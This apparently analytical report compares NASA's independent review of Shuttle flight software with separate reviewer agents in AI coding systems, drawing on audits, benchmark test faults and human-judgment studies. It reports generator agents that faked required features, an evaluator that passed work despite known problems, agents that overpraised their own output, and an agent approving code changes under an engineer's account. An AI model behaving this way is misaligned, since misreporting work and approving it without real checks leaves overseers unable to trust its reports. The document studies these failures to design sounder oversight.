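| Deferred as minor matters of documentation or maintenance | 29 |
| Rejected as invalid or as needing no change to the software | 133 |

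These counts could mean that NASA ignored good advice or that Intermetrics made many unimportant recommendations. NASA replied that it had implemented every recommendation critical to flight. Intermetrics had not contested any of NASA's decisions and told GAO that it generally agreed with them. This is weak support for NASA's account, because Intermetrics depended on the Shuttle program for its contract.

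### The managers' case for ending the review

The Shuttle program planned to end Intermetrics's review by the end of fiscal year 1991. Program managers said that the problems Intermetrics found were either insignificant or ones that NASA's own checks would have caught. They pointed out that the Shuttle had never had a serious software problem in flight, and they thought the $4 million was needed more elsewhere in the program. In 1992 they acknowledged that the review had been useful and said they would keep it if money were not an issue, but they did not think it reduced risk enough to justify its cost.

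IBM's figures, reported in the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), were the best evidence that the review duplicated other work. IBM's internal checks found about 80 percent of errors before it built each new version of the software, and 98 percent before it first released the version. Between 1981 and the end of the study, released versions contained 16 known "severity 1" errors, meaning errors that could have destroyed a Shuttle or killed its crew. Eight of these were still in the software when it flew, but none took effect in flight. When IBM found an error, it searched for similar ones and changed its inspections to catch that type in future.

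This is an impressive record for about 500,000 lines of code, but the percentages cover only known errors, because nobody can count undetected ones.

GAO rejected the argument from past success, reasoning that independent review exists to provide extra assurance and, at its best, should find no significant errors. That is a weak reply to managers who have to choose between expenses, and they were entitled to ask for better evidence. If finding few errors means the review is working and finding many means the software needs it, no result could ever justify ending it.

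### What the reviewers had caught

NASA asked the National Research Council for another study and kept the review contract while that study was under way. By 1992, however, the program planned to end the review that October. It had already cut the number of reviewers from 40 to 24 and the areas they covered from 15 to 6. The dropped areas included payload software and the software that manages backup equipment. The remaining review cost $3.2 million a year, while the program spent well over $100 million a year on flight software. The review's share was about 3 percent, far below the 10 to 15 percent that Neal and colleagues gave as typical.

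The National Research Council committee that described the four forms of IV&V also carried out the study. In its interim report of July 1992, the committee opposed ending the review. It counted 37 discrepancy reports that the reviewers had written or prompted, 12 of them for severity 1 errors. Another three concerned errors that could have been fatal only in situations that flight procedures or the Shuttle's physical limits were supposed to prevent.

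Four of the 12 severity 1 errors involved the connection between IBM's primary software and the backup software, which Rockwell wrote. One could have shut down all the main engines. If the crew had needed the backup software while aborting a launch, the other three could have destroyed the Shuttle and killed everyone aboard. The developers' own checks had missed these errors.

These four reports are the best evidence against the managers' claim of duplication. Each developer's inspectors compared one description of the software with a more detailed one, such as a requirement with a design, and did not look far beyond their own company's part. They generally did not ask whether the requirement was right, and they paid little attention to unusual combinations of failures. Similarly, a reviewer agent would duplicate the working agent's checks if it only reran that agent's tests, but not if it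 questioned the criteria or examined how two agents' work fits together.

NASA rated the severity of errors without considering how likely they were to take effect, so 12 reports do not mean 12 prevented accidents. The developers' later tests might also have caught some of the errors.

The reviewers also found that, after an upgrade to the Shuttle's computers, programmers had used parts of memory addresses that were reserved for the processor. This could have made the program jump to an unknown location. NASA rated the five reports of this problem as minor because the fix changed only documentation and the compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the computer. Intermetrics supplied the compiler, which probably helped its reviewers find the problem but also meant they were partly checking their own company's product.

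The committee compared the review's cost, $3.2 million a year, with the roughly $2 billion NASA had paid for Endeavour, the Shuttle that replaced Challenger. Even without counting the crew's lives, the review would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of losing a Shuttle by 0.16 percentage points, or 1 in 625. The committee thought nobody could estimate such probabilities accurately, so it could not prove that the review met this threshold. Instead, it cited potentially catastrophic errors that the reviewers had found and others had missed.

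The claim that the software had matured was also doubtful. The two most recent updates had changed 28,000 and 32,000 lines, more than any others since 1983, and many of the original developers had left.

The managers proposed spending the money elsewhere, but the committee heard of no better use for it. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center offered to take over part of the work, but its staff would have checked only whether contractors followed their procedures, without examining the software itself. Ending the contract would have been hard to reverse, because no NASA office had enough qualified people to replace the reviewers and IBM estimated that a new employee needed at least two years to understand the software.

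The committee had said that the process was inadequate without independent review. IBM, Rockwell and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center each objected that the evidence did not support this for their own part of the work. The committee replied that it had judged the process as a whole. This is convincing for the errors between the primary and backup software, because neither developer's checks had covered them properly.

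NASA decided to keep the review in its current form as a permanent part of the Shuttle program. The reviewers kept their funding but gained no independence.

### The Intelsat rescue

In May 1992, while the committee was at work, Endeavour's crew tried to reach and repair a communications satellite called Intelsat. The software routine that calculated the engine firings for the approach failed to produce an answer because it compared the Shuttle's position and velocity, stored as high-precision numbers, with limits stored at a lower precision. NASA nearly abandoned the rescue before ground controllers sent up a value that worked.

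IBM had written the routine to its requirements, but the requirements specified the wrong precision for the numbers. The routine had passed all its tests before the flight because it matched the requirements. The pharmacy's seven-day notice would pass its tests for the same reason.

Intermetrics had already been looking for errors of this type. After an earlier report about precision, the Shuttle Avionics Software Control Board, which approved changes to the software, asked the developers and Intermetrics to find similar cases. Intermetrics built a tool that found more than 3,400 places where the primary software mixed levels of precision. To save money, the program then limited the detailed analysis to functions it considered critical to safety, and the approach routine was not one of them.

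The National Research Council committee thought Intermetrics might well have found the error if it had continued. That is plausible, but analysts working through thousands of cases can overlook one. Intermetrics was also doing this work under the systems engineering part of its contract, not as the independent reviewer.

IV&V normally concentrates on critical functions, but the committee objected to the program making that choice for its own reviewers. It concluded that the reviewers had good technical independence but little managerial or financial independence, and repeated the 1988 panel's advice to move responsibility for the review outside the program.

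GAO nevertheless lists its similar 1991 recommendation as implemented on its page for *Space Shuttle*. According to the page, NASA published requirements for checking flight software in November 1991 and made safety and quality staff responsible for monitoring compliance. But the program still planned to end the review the following year, and in 1993 the committee found that NASA had not yet moved responsibility for it outside the program. GAO can therefore list a recommendation as implemented after an agency writes a policy, even if the agency's reviewers have not become more independent.

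### The West Virginia program and the audits of 2003 and 2014

While the Shuttle program was planning to stop paying for review, Congress required NASA to give West Virginia University $10 million for an IV&V facility, which opened in Fairmont in 1994. NASA's Office of Safety and Mission Assurance, which is separate from the projects under review, later ran the program there.

In 2003 the NASA Office of Inspector General found that NASA had not given the facility a complete list of its software projects. The facility's reviewers therefore could not identify every project that might need IV&V or tell its manager to apply the selection criteria. The auditors warned that this could affect mission-critical projects, but their summary gives no count of missing projects and describes no resulting failure. NASA agreed with the intent of their recommendations and began making changes.

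By 2014 the main obstacle to reviewing more projects was money. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014) reported that NASA had identified 17 projects for review in fiscal year 2014 but funded only 13. The president's budget would have covered nine, and Congress added $7.8 million for four more. The four unfunded projects had to accept the risk or reduce it in some other way.

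The program spent $37.5 million in 2013, including $12.3 million on facilities and program operations. NASA did not own the original building and had no legal obligation to pay its running costs, but it had paid about $82.8 million for them over 20 years. In 2013 it spent $3.41 million on this building, where program staff occupied about 20,000 square feet, and $556,000 to rent about 27,000 square feet next door.

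The auditors estimated that NASA could save up to $9.7 million over four years by using cheaper offices. That is about $2.4 million a year, enough to review roughly one more project at the average cost of the four that Congress added, but not enough to pay for all four missing reviews.

The fixed costs also meant that budget cuts would come mostly out of reviews. NASA expected the program's total budget to fall 21 percent, from $39.1 million in 2014 to $31 million in 2018. Spending on reviews would fall 29 percent, from $25.5 million to $18 million.

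The auditors were also concerned that NASA kept poor records of why it accepted the risk of going without review. In 2009 NASA identified the software for TDRS-K, a communications relay satellite, as a candidate for IV&V but had no money to review it. The project's managers arranged extra checks by people outside the development organization, but kept control of those checks and their budget. After launch, the software let noise from a gyroscope interfere with the satellite's operations, making it harder to reach the right orbit, and controllers had to send up a correction.

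The auditors objected that the project's risk database contained nothing about the error, so other projects could not learn from it. They did not claim that independent reviewers would have caught the error, though the IV&V program had listed reaching orbit as a high-risk function. The next satellite in the series, TDRS-L, was among the four projects without funding for review in 2014.

NASA's outside safety advisers had already recommended a formal waiver process in January 2013. NASA changed its rules but did not explicitly require anyone to record why a project could accept the risk. After the audit, NASA agreed to add that requirement by June 2015.

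### Who may waive review now

The current rule gives the final decision to NASA's Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance. NASA's *SWE-223*, a page of its software handbook, sets out the procedure for a project that wants to reduce or omit its review:

1. The project describes its software, the risks, and what it wants to leave out. It must explain how it will reduce the added risk and give evidence that the change will not compromise safety or performance.
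2. The safety organization at the project's NASA center reviews the request.
3. An IV&V advisory board examines it and makes a recommendation.
4. The Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance approves or rejects it.

A project manager who is short of time or money can't waive the review on their own. The reviewers' funding is separate from the project's budget. A project also can't choose a more lenient reviewer, because the Fairmont facility is the only permitted provider, but this leaves NASA with no ready replacement if the facility lacks staff.

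The rule controls what projects may ask for but does not guarantee funding for the reviews. The advisory board sets the reviews' scope each year within NASA's budget, and in 2014 the board included representatives of the directorates that run the projects. A large enough budget cut could reduce coverage across the agency even if every project followed the procedure.

### The proposed cut of 2025 and the hiring of 2026

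In its budget for fiscal year 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting the IV&V program's funding by about two-thirds from its 2024 level, according to *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut* (Beard, 2025). Beard listed the amounts by account in *NASA responds to questions about budget cut for Fairmont IV&V facility*.

| NASA account | 2024, in millions | Proposed for 2026, in millions |
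|---|---|---|
| Safety, Security and Mission Services | $39.2 | $9.9 |
| Exploration | $3.3 | $2.0 |
| Space Operations | $0.8 | $0.7 |
| Science | $0 | $1.2 |
| Total | $43.3 | $13.8 |

NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) proposed cutting the whole agency's budget by about a quarter, and the program's reduction was much deeper. NASA said it would reduce and restructure the program as part of consolidating its technical oversight, and would use the $9.9 million to support its Moon and Mars programs. It did not say how many employees or reviews this would affect.

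The proposed $13.8 million was only slightly more than the program had spent on facilities and operations in 2013. The program moved into a single building in 2022 and gave up leased offices, according to the encyclopedia article *Katherine Johnson Independent Verification and Validation Facility*, so its overhead may have fallen. Even so, the proposed budget would probably have left little for reviews.

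Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts to NASA. It provided $24.438 billion for 2026, about $400 million less than in 2025, according to *Great News for NASA in the House-Senate FY2026 Appropriations Report*. A table from the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists $3.0 billion for the account that supplies most of the review program's money, about 3 percent less than the year before. The program used little more than 1 percent of that account in 2024, so this total does not show how much the reviewers received. In April 2026 the administration again proposed a large cut to NASA, 23 percent for fiscal year 2027, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026).

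NASA's leadership has meanwhile supported the facility. Administrator Jared Isaacman visited in March 2026 and praised its work, according to *Capito Visits NASA IV&V Facility with NASA Administrator* (2026), from Senator Shelley Moore Capito's office. In August the facility swore in new civil servants after hiring 51, according to NASA's *For West Virginia Engineer, Home Is Where the Heart Is* (2026). The program had only 44 civil servants in 2014, when contractors made up 224 of its 273 staff.

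NASA hired the new employees to bring essential positions into the civil service, and at least one had already worked at the facility as a contractor, so the number of hires does not show how much the program's capacity has grown. Employing civil servants gives the program some protection, because a manager can't remove them by letting a contract expire, as the Shuttle program planned to do. The cuts to the Pentagon's test office show that this protection is limited.

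### Five ways independence weakens

NASA's reviewers lost independence in several ways that would not appear on an organization chart. Each could also happen to an AI reviewer agent.

| What weakens the review | Example at NASA | Equivalent for a reviewer agent |
|---|---|---|
| The people under review control the budget | The Shuttle program cut the reviewers from 40 to 24 | The development team limits how long the agent may run |
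| Others control what reviewers see | The Fairmont facility had no complete list of projects | The working agent chooses which files to pass on |
| Managers waive the review or its findings | TDRS-K flew without independent review | A person marks a task as too small to need checking |
| Reviewers and developers share assumptions | Intermetrics supplied the compiler used for the flight software | Both agents accept the same reading of the request |
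| Nobody has to act on the findings | 51 of 219 recommendations were awaiting a decision | The agent's objections stay in a log |

Whoever controls the budget can cause several of the other problems. When the Shuttle program reduced the review, it removed nine areas from it without having to justify a waiver for each. Even with separate funding, senior officials can make the same kind of cut, as the 2025 proposal showed.

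The National Research Council committee also found that NASA's headquarters safety office did not routinely receive reports of software problems. Its staff spent much of their time trying to get information, and several were glad to attend the committee's meetings because they could learn what was happening in the Shuttle's software program. A reviewer agent is even less likely to hear about a missing document from a colleague.

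Waivers are sometimes reasonable, because changing old software can introduce new errors, but they can also leave serious errors in place. The Shuttle's reviewers found seven severity 1 errors involving aborted flights, and the program waived six of them. On one mission the primary software flew with 50 waivers, all carried over from an earlier flight. Anyone reading a list of waivers needs to know why someone accepted each risk and whether the reason still applies.

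There is less evidence on shared assumptions. The committee found no case in which peer pressure had stifled an objection, but it found an old assumption that people had stopped questioning. Programmers used low-precision numbers by default to save memory, although the Shuttle's computers had more than twice as much memory as they had on the first flight. Using high precision throughout the Intelsat routine would have prevented its failure.

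Accounts differ on what the Shuttle's reviewers could do when managers dismissed a finding. GAO wrote in 1991 that Intermetrics could appeal to NASA headquarters but had not yet done so. Two years later, the committee wrote that the reviewers had no higher authority to turn to. Letting reviewers block every change they disliked could have stopped some changes needlessly, since Intermetrics accepted NASA's decision to reject 133 of its recommendations.

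## Acceptance criteria written by AI and checked by agents or people

The Shuttle's reviewers examined requirements that people had written. In some recent systems, an AI agent proposes the acceptance criteria for its own work just before it starts, and another agent has to accept them. Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described one in *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026). A harness is the software that gives agents their instructions and tools and passes work between them.

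### How two agents agree on what counts as done

The system has a planner, a generator (the working agent) that writes the software, and an evaluator (the reviewer agent).

1. A person writes a request of one to four sentences.
2. The planner expands it into a full product specification. Its instructions tell it to be ambitious but to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in those would spread to everything built on them.
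3. The generator picks one feature and proposes what it will build and how to verify success.
4. The evaluator reviews the proposal. The two agents exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract" for this piece of work, and only then does the generator write code.
5. The generator builds the feature, checks its own work and hands it over.
6. The evaluator operates the running program through a web browser, as a user would, and tests it against the contract. It also grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of problems.

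Rajasekaran tried this with a one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games, with a level editor, a sprite editor (for drawing characters and objects), behaviors for those characters, and a way to play the result. The planner turned the sentence into 16 features over ten sprints. The contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria, all for the level editor. The published examples are specific and easy to test.

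| Criterion in the contract | What the evaluator found |
|---|---|
| Dragging with the rectangle tool fills an area with the selected tile | The tool placed tiles only where the drag started and ended |
| The user can select and delete the points where characters appear | The delete key needed two settings, and clicking on a character changed only one |
| Another program can reorder the frames of an animation | The server mistook the word "reorder" for a frame number and returned an error |

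All three are faults in the code. Rajasekaran gives no example of the evaluator rejecting or changing a proposed criterion, and does not say how many rounds the negotiations took. The account is therefore evidence that the evaluator checked code against criteria, but it offers very little evidence of how well the evaluator reviewed the criteria.

### Costs and failures

Rajasekaran gave the same request to a single agent for comparison. Both versions used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best coding model.

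| System | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 | Characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls |
| Planner, generator and evaluator | 6 hours | $200 | A playable game with some rough edges |

The rough edges included a character that sank into a platform and a wall too large to jump past. The full system clearly produced the better program, but each system ran only once, and the person who judged the results had also designed the full system. The full system also had a planner, took far more time and cost 22 times as much, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the contracts.

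A later version used Claude Opus 4.6 and had no sprints. The evaluator instead checked the whole program after each round of building. This version presumably had no contracts either, since the agents had negotiated one for each sprint. Rajasekaran asked this version to build a music production program and published the cost of each phase. The table groups these costs by type of work.

| Work | Cost | Share of total |
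|---|---|---|
| Planning | $0.46 | Under 1 percent |
| First round of building | $71.08 | 57 percent |
| Three rounds of evaluation | $10.39 | 8 percent |
| Two further rounds of building | $42.77 | 34 percent |

Evaluation took 8 percent of the budget, within the usual 5 to 15 percent for human reviewers. The development work that followed the evaluator's findings cost four times as much. Much of that money went to features that the specification required but the first round had left out or faked. For example, users could not drag sound clips along the timeline, and the record button did not record anything.

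In early runs, the evaluator identified real problems but judged them minor and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially and missed unusual cases. Rajasekaran read its logs for judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the grades seemed reasonable. Even then, the evaluator missed small layout problems, awkward controls, and faults in features that a user reaches only after several steps.

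Rajasekaran observed that agents confidently praise their own work even when it is mediocre. A separate evaluator also tends to be generous, but making it skeptical was much easier. However, it learned one person's standard. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* likewise treats human oversight as important for setting up the evaluator and checking its quality.

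With the newer model, the evaluator was no longer worth using on tasks that the generator could do reliably alone, though it still helped with harder ones. It is plausible that a more capable generator needs less checking for coding errors. The same doesn't follow for errors in the criteria, because a more capable generator will more reliably build what a wrong criterion requires.

### How independent the evaluator was

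The evaluator had some technical independence, because it followed its own instructions and used the running program instead of relying on the generator's account. But the two agents ran on the same model, so they may have shared some misreadings. The evaluator also started from the generator's proposal instead of first writing its own criteria. This arrangement resembles embedded IV&V, in which reviewers attend the developers' meetings and may approve a faulty group decision.

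The evaluator had only partial managerial independence. It could fail a sprint, whereas the Shuttle's reviewers could not block a change. But before the sprint, it had to agree with the generator on what to test, while NASA's reviewers decide that for themselves. Rajasekaran describes no third party who could settle a disagreement or would notice if the agents dropped an important criterion while negotiating.

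The person running the system, not the generator, controlled the evaluator's budget. Rajasekaran reduced the evaluator's checks when simplifying the system, and had evidence that the newer model needed fewer. Someone with a tighter budget could make the same change without such evidence, as the Shuttle's managers did.

No agent was assigned to compare the contract with the person's original sentence. The evaluator was supposed to make sure that the generator was "building the right thing", but the planner had defined what that was, and Rajasekaran mentions no review of the planner's specification. The specification included sound effects, an AI-assisted level designer and links for sharing games, none of which were in the request. Rajasekaran had told the planner to be ambitious and to include AI features, so these additions were welcome, but a reviewer who had only the request could not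 have traced them to it.

A harmful addition could enter in the same way. If the planner wrote the pharmacy's seven-day notice into the specification, the evaluator would probably accept a test for it, because the test would match the specification.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a product feature in which the user writes a description of success and a separate grader compares the agent's output with it. The grader starts with a fresh context, without the working agent's conversation or reasoning. The working agent no longer sets the criteria, but the user has to write them and may not think of the delivery time either.

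### Criteria from several models, approved by a person

Reviewers can also examine a proposed criterion by asking several models for their own version. Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering*, built a prototype for this. A person enters a user story or a plain request, and up to four models (FLAN-T5-Large, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3) each propose acceptance criteria, which the prototype displays side by side. The person selects some, edits them or asks for new ones, and then submits a final version. The prototype records every step.

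It can also search a collection of user stories and criteria for similar examples, add them to the models' instructions and show them to the person. The examples come from other projects, so they may suggest a missing type of condition but can't supply a fact such as the pharmacy's delivery time.

Abbasi and colleagues collected data from participants but report no results. They do not give the number of participants, the number of edits or any measure of whether the final criteria were correct, so it is unknown whether disagreement between the models pointed to real errors. They plan to study whether people revise criteria more often when the models disagree, but this would be only indirect evidence, because people may rewrite a correct criterion or leave a wrong one alone.

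The idea has some support from the Space Station project, where four people separately translated the same paragraph into tables and produced four different results. If four models proposed notice periods of 3, 7, 10 and 14 days, the pharmacist would see that the request had left the period undecided. But if all four proposed seven days, the comparison would not reveal that gap, and the pharmacist might take the agreement as confirmation.

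The researchers state that submitting a final version records the person's decision but does not establish that the criteria are correct. In their own example, about a banking program, the final version contains similar criteria from two models about updating an account balance.

### Tests that were wrong after three experts had approved them

SWE-bench Verified, a test of AI coding ability, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and its solution counts as correct if it passes tests that the model has not seen. These tests serve as acceptance criteria, but people wrote them as part of the original fix.

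The tests had already been reviewed in 2024, when OpenAI had software engineers examine 1,699 problems and remove those with unclear descriptions or unsuitable tests. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers took part, with three separately reviewing each problem.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. The audit found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems reviewed. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

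| Fault | Share of audited problems | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test requires an implementation detail that the description doesn't mention | 35.5 percent | 49 | A test works only if the solution has a function named `get_annotation` |
| The test checks behavior that the description doesn't request | 18.8 percent | 26 | The description covers one fault, but the tests cover three |
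| Other | 5.1 percent | 7 | – |

The first two faults make a test reject solutions that do everything the description asks. The auditors chose problems that a model often failed, and faulty tests are more common among those, so the 59.4 percent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems had no faults, the 82 faulty ones would be 16 percent of the total, more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10 percent.

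Three experts had approved each of the 82 problems. The later auditors had more reviewers and knew that a capable model had repeatedly failed these problems. A reviewer who only reads a test may not think of other valid ways to solve the problem, so trying several independent solutions against a criterion may reveal faults that careful reading misses.

Passing a faulty test is not good evidence of a correct solution either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes. Tests can also accept inadequate work. METR (2026) found that project maintainers would not have accepted many solutions that passed.

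When an agent writes both the tests and the code, an overly specific test passes at first because the agent's own solution fits it. The test can fail later, when someone rewrites the code in another valid way.

### Agents and engineers review the same tests

OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that one too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* provides a rare comparison of agents and people reviewing the same criteria. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated these, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

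| | Agents with a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4 percent) | 249 (34.1 percent) |
| Tasks whose main fault was a test that checked too little | 4.1 percent | 9.4 percent |

The two reviews differ most in the second row, tests that check too little, where the agents identified fewer than half as many as the engineers did. Such a test accepts an incomplete solution, so the reviewer has to notice a missing requirement, which is hard for anyone. However, the engineers could also be wrong, and they could look at the agents' analysis after forming their own opinion. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of broken tasks may be higher. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

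*Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) similarly found that models were useful for picking out AI-generated specifications that probably contained errors, but not reliable enough to make the final decision. The paper compared the models' judgments with the majority verdict of three people.

Tests and task instructions often disagree because people write them separately. Rana and Ivanov (2026) call this "artifact drift" in *Anchor*, and cite a benchmark in which an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks. They generate the instructions, starting data, reference solution and tests from a single formal specification. In the 300 resulting tasks, doing nothing always failed and the reference solution always passed. But they acknowledge that the specification may contain a wrong business rule. The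 instructions and tests would then both contain the mistake, and both checks would still succeed.

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, one author wrote the tests and another wrote a reference solution, in separate workspaces, so that the tests would reflect the specification and not one particular solution. Each new test had to fail before its feature existed and pass afterward. Human reviewers inspected the tasks before and after four coding models attempted them. Writing the tests and solution separately can expose a test whose author misread the specification. If the specification itself is wrong, the two authors will probably agree, and only the human reviewers might notice.

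### How well people judge criteria written by AI

Few studies measure how well people review AI-written criteria. The most direct is *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026). An assertion is a very small acceptance criterion, a line of code that raises an error if the program's result does not meet a stated condition.

The researchers recruited 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a description and an AI-written assertion, and judged whether the assertions were correct. They could assume that the functions worked. About half of the assertions were wrong, meaning that each would reject at least one correct result. A test that does this because its author misread the specification is called a false oracle.

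| | Correct assertions | Incorrect assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Share that programmers judged correctly | 74 percent | 49 percent |
| Average time when the judgment was right | 103 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Average time when the judgment was wrong | 108 seconds | 97 seconds |

Participants rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Programming experience made no measurable difference.

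The hardest case was a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, each once. The wrong assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it expected [1, 1] instead of [1]. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the error.

At these rates, a single reviewer removes only some of the errors. Suppose an agent proposes 100 criteria and 20 of them are wrong. A person who performs like the average participant approves 59 of the correct criteria and 10 of the wrong ones. The share of wrong criteria falls from 20 percent to about 15 percent. Someone also has to spend time on the 31 rejected criteria, 21 of which were correct.

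Agents often explain the criteria they propose, but explanations did not make the programmers more accurate overall. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, they judged less accurately than with an exact explanation and were more confident than with no explanation.

Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. Most compared each assertion with the description part by part. They often used an example that would break the assertion, but usually to confirm an error they already suspected. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgments, and those 12 included 7 of the 11 wrong judgments. Requiring reviewers to look for a counterexample to every criterion might help, but the researchers did not test this.

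The functions were short exercises, and the assertions were in code, which may be harder to judge than plain English. In other ways the experiment was easier than ordinary work, because participants knew they were looking for errors and every error was detectable from the description. A person who reads "seven days' supply" has nothing in the text to compare it with, so this experiment can't show how often people would catch such a criterion.

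The evidence is weaker for criteria in plain language. In *From Law to Gherkin*, Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025) had two AI models turn Canadian food-safety rules into 60 specifications written as short scenarios. Ten students rated the specifications, with two students reading each one. They considered 94 percent mostly or fully complete and 100 percent mostly or fully clear, though their comments mentioned omissions and invented content. There was no answer key, so the high ratings could reflect good specifications or lenient students. Students judged three specifications implausible, but both readers objected to only one of them. The researchers did not measure review time.

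A few errors in AI-written criteria may greatly weaken the tests based on them. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), an AI model drafted specifications for eight small programming tasks. A person had to add or correct only five of the 38 rules needed, and those five all concerned errors or boundary cases. In the four tasks affected, tests based on the uncorrected drafts caught far fewer bugs. A reviewer with limited time should therefore probably start by checking what happens when an input is missing, extreme or invalid. Earlier research on requirements inspections, cited in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), similarly found that reviewers who looked for specific kinds of defect found more than those with a general checklist.

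### Approval without checking

Reading every criterion takes longer than many people will accept. At 100 seconds each, about the average in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, the 27 criteria for the game maker's third sprint would take 45 minutes. If the other nine contracts were equally long, a person would need seven and a half hours to check all the criteria, which is longer than the six hours the agents took to build the program.

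Nobody seems to have measured how often people approve acceptance criteria without reading them, but there is evidence about related habits. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) relied heavily on an agent's plan when they reviewed its work, assuming that the agent had followed the plan and that a good plan meant good output. One developer suggested that reliable tests could make reviewing the code unnecessary. Skipping the code review would be reasonable if someone had checked the tests, but in the workflow considered here the agent also writes the tests.

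*How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (2025) reports that students felt less responsible for tests ChatGPT wrote for them than for tests they wrote themselves. They were also more inclined to accept ChatGPT's tests uncritically, even though they complained that these tests missed unusual cases and did not match the requirements well.

Asking for approval more often may not help, because people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing this for permission requests. It also cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often. They may have been watching for signs of trouble instead of judging each request. Watching can work for actions a person sees as they happen, but a person watching the agent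 work would see no such sign of a wrong criterion.

A required approval may not come from a person. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* cites a twelve-week study of a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to approve each change to its main code. Of the 263 changes merged under this rule, 71 (27 percent) were approved only by an AI agent using the technical lead's account. Those approvals appeared under the name of a senior engineer who may never have seen the changes.

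## Two 2026 experiments with separate reviewer agents

Two experiments from October 2026 measured what a separate reviewer agent adds to a working agent's own checks. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) counted how many planted faults each agent's tests would detect. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether checking helped agents complete more tasks. In both, a separate reviewer did better on average than the working agent checking itself. Neither experiment had a reviewer judge criteria that the working agent had proposed.

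### The three kinds of independence, adapted to agents

Sion and April took the three kinds of independence from IEEE Std 1012 and restated them for software agents.

| Kind | What it means for agents |
|---|---|
| Technical | The reviewer does not share the working agent's conversation, reasoning or files, and may run on a different model |
| Managerial | The process that runs the working agent does not start, configure or stop the reviewer |
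| Financial, renamed "incentive" | The reviewer's objective does not depend on the working agent's success |

Financial independence changes the most, because the new version covers the reviewer's own incentives instead of who controls its budget. An agent's instructions or training may reward it for approving work. A reviewer that is counted as successful whenever all the tests pass has the same incentive as the agent that wrote the code.

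Sion and April also set rules for how the two agents interact. The working agent's own tests never count as sufficient evidence. The reviewer keeps its tests hidden so that the working agent can't write code just to pass them. When a test fails, the working agent receives only a counterexample: the input, what the program did, and the requirement this violates.

The reviewer also reports faults without repairing them. Sion and April argue that a reviewer who repairs faults becomes a second developer, with a developer's incentives. The Space Station's reviewers kept their tables out of the specification for much the same reason. Zhang and colleagues gave their reviewer a similar instruction, "REPORT it, don't repair it", though they let it suggest how to resolve a problem. Neither team compared this rule with letting the reviewer make corrections, so its value for agents is supported only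 by the argument about incentives.

### Tests from the specification, then from the code

In the full version of Sion and April's procedure, review has two phases:

1. The reviewer receives the specification and the name of the program to test, but not the code. It writes tests and lists any questions that the specification leaves open. It can't change these tests later.
2. The reviewer then reads the code and may add tests. It also receives up to six slightly altered versions of the program that its tests failed to catch, and can write tests for those.

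The experiment's software runs the tests on the program and returns counterexamples to the working agent, which can correct the program or reject a counterexample that contradicts the specification. This continues for up to three rounds.

Sion and April tried the procedure on three small Python services, each with a specification of ten requirements. They wrote the first one, for documents and payments, and planted 14 faults in it. To avoid relying only on faults of their own design, they had two other AI models write a room-booking service with 17 faults and an equipment-loan service with 15. Each of the 46 faults was a single change to a correct program. The changed program had to pass a few basic tests that the working agent could see and fail a more thorough set that was hidden from the agent.

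Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the working agent and also acted as a reviewer in a fresh context. GPT-5.5 was the reviewer from another provider. Five runs per service gave 230 chances to detect a fault.

| Who wrote the tests | Documents | Booking | Loans | Average | Extra tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working agent | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | – |
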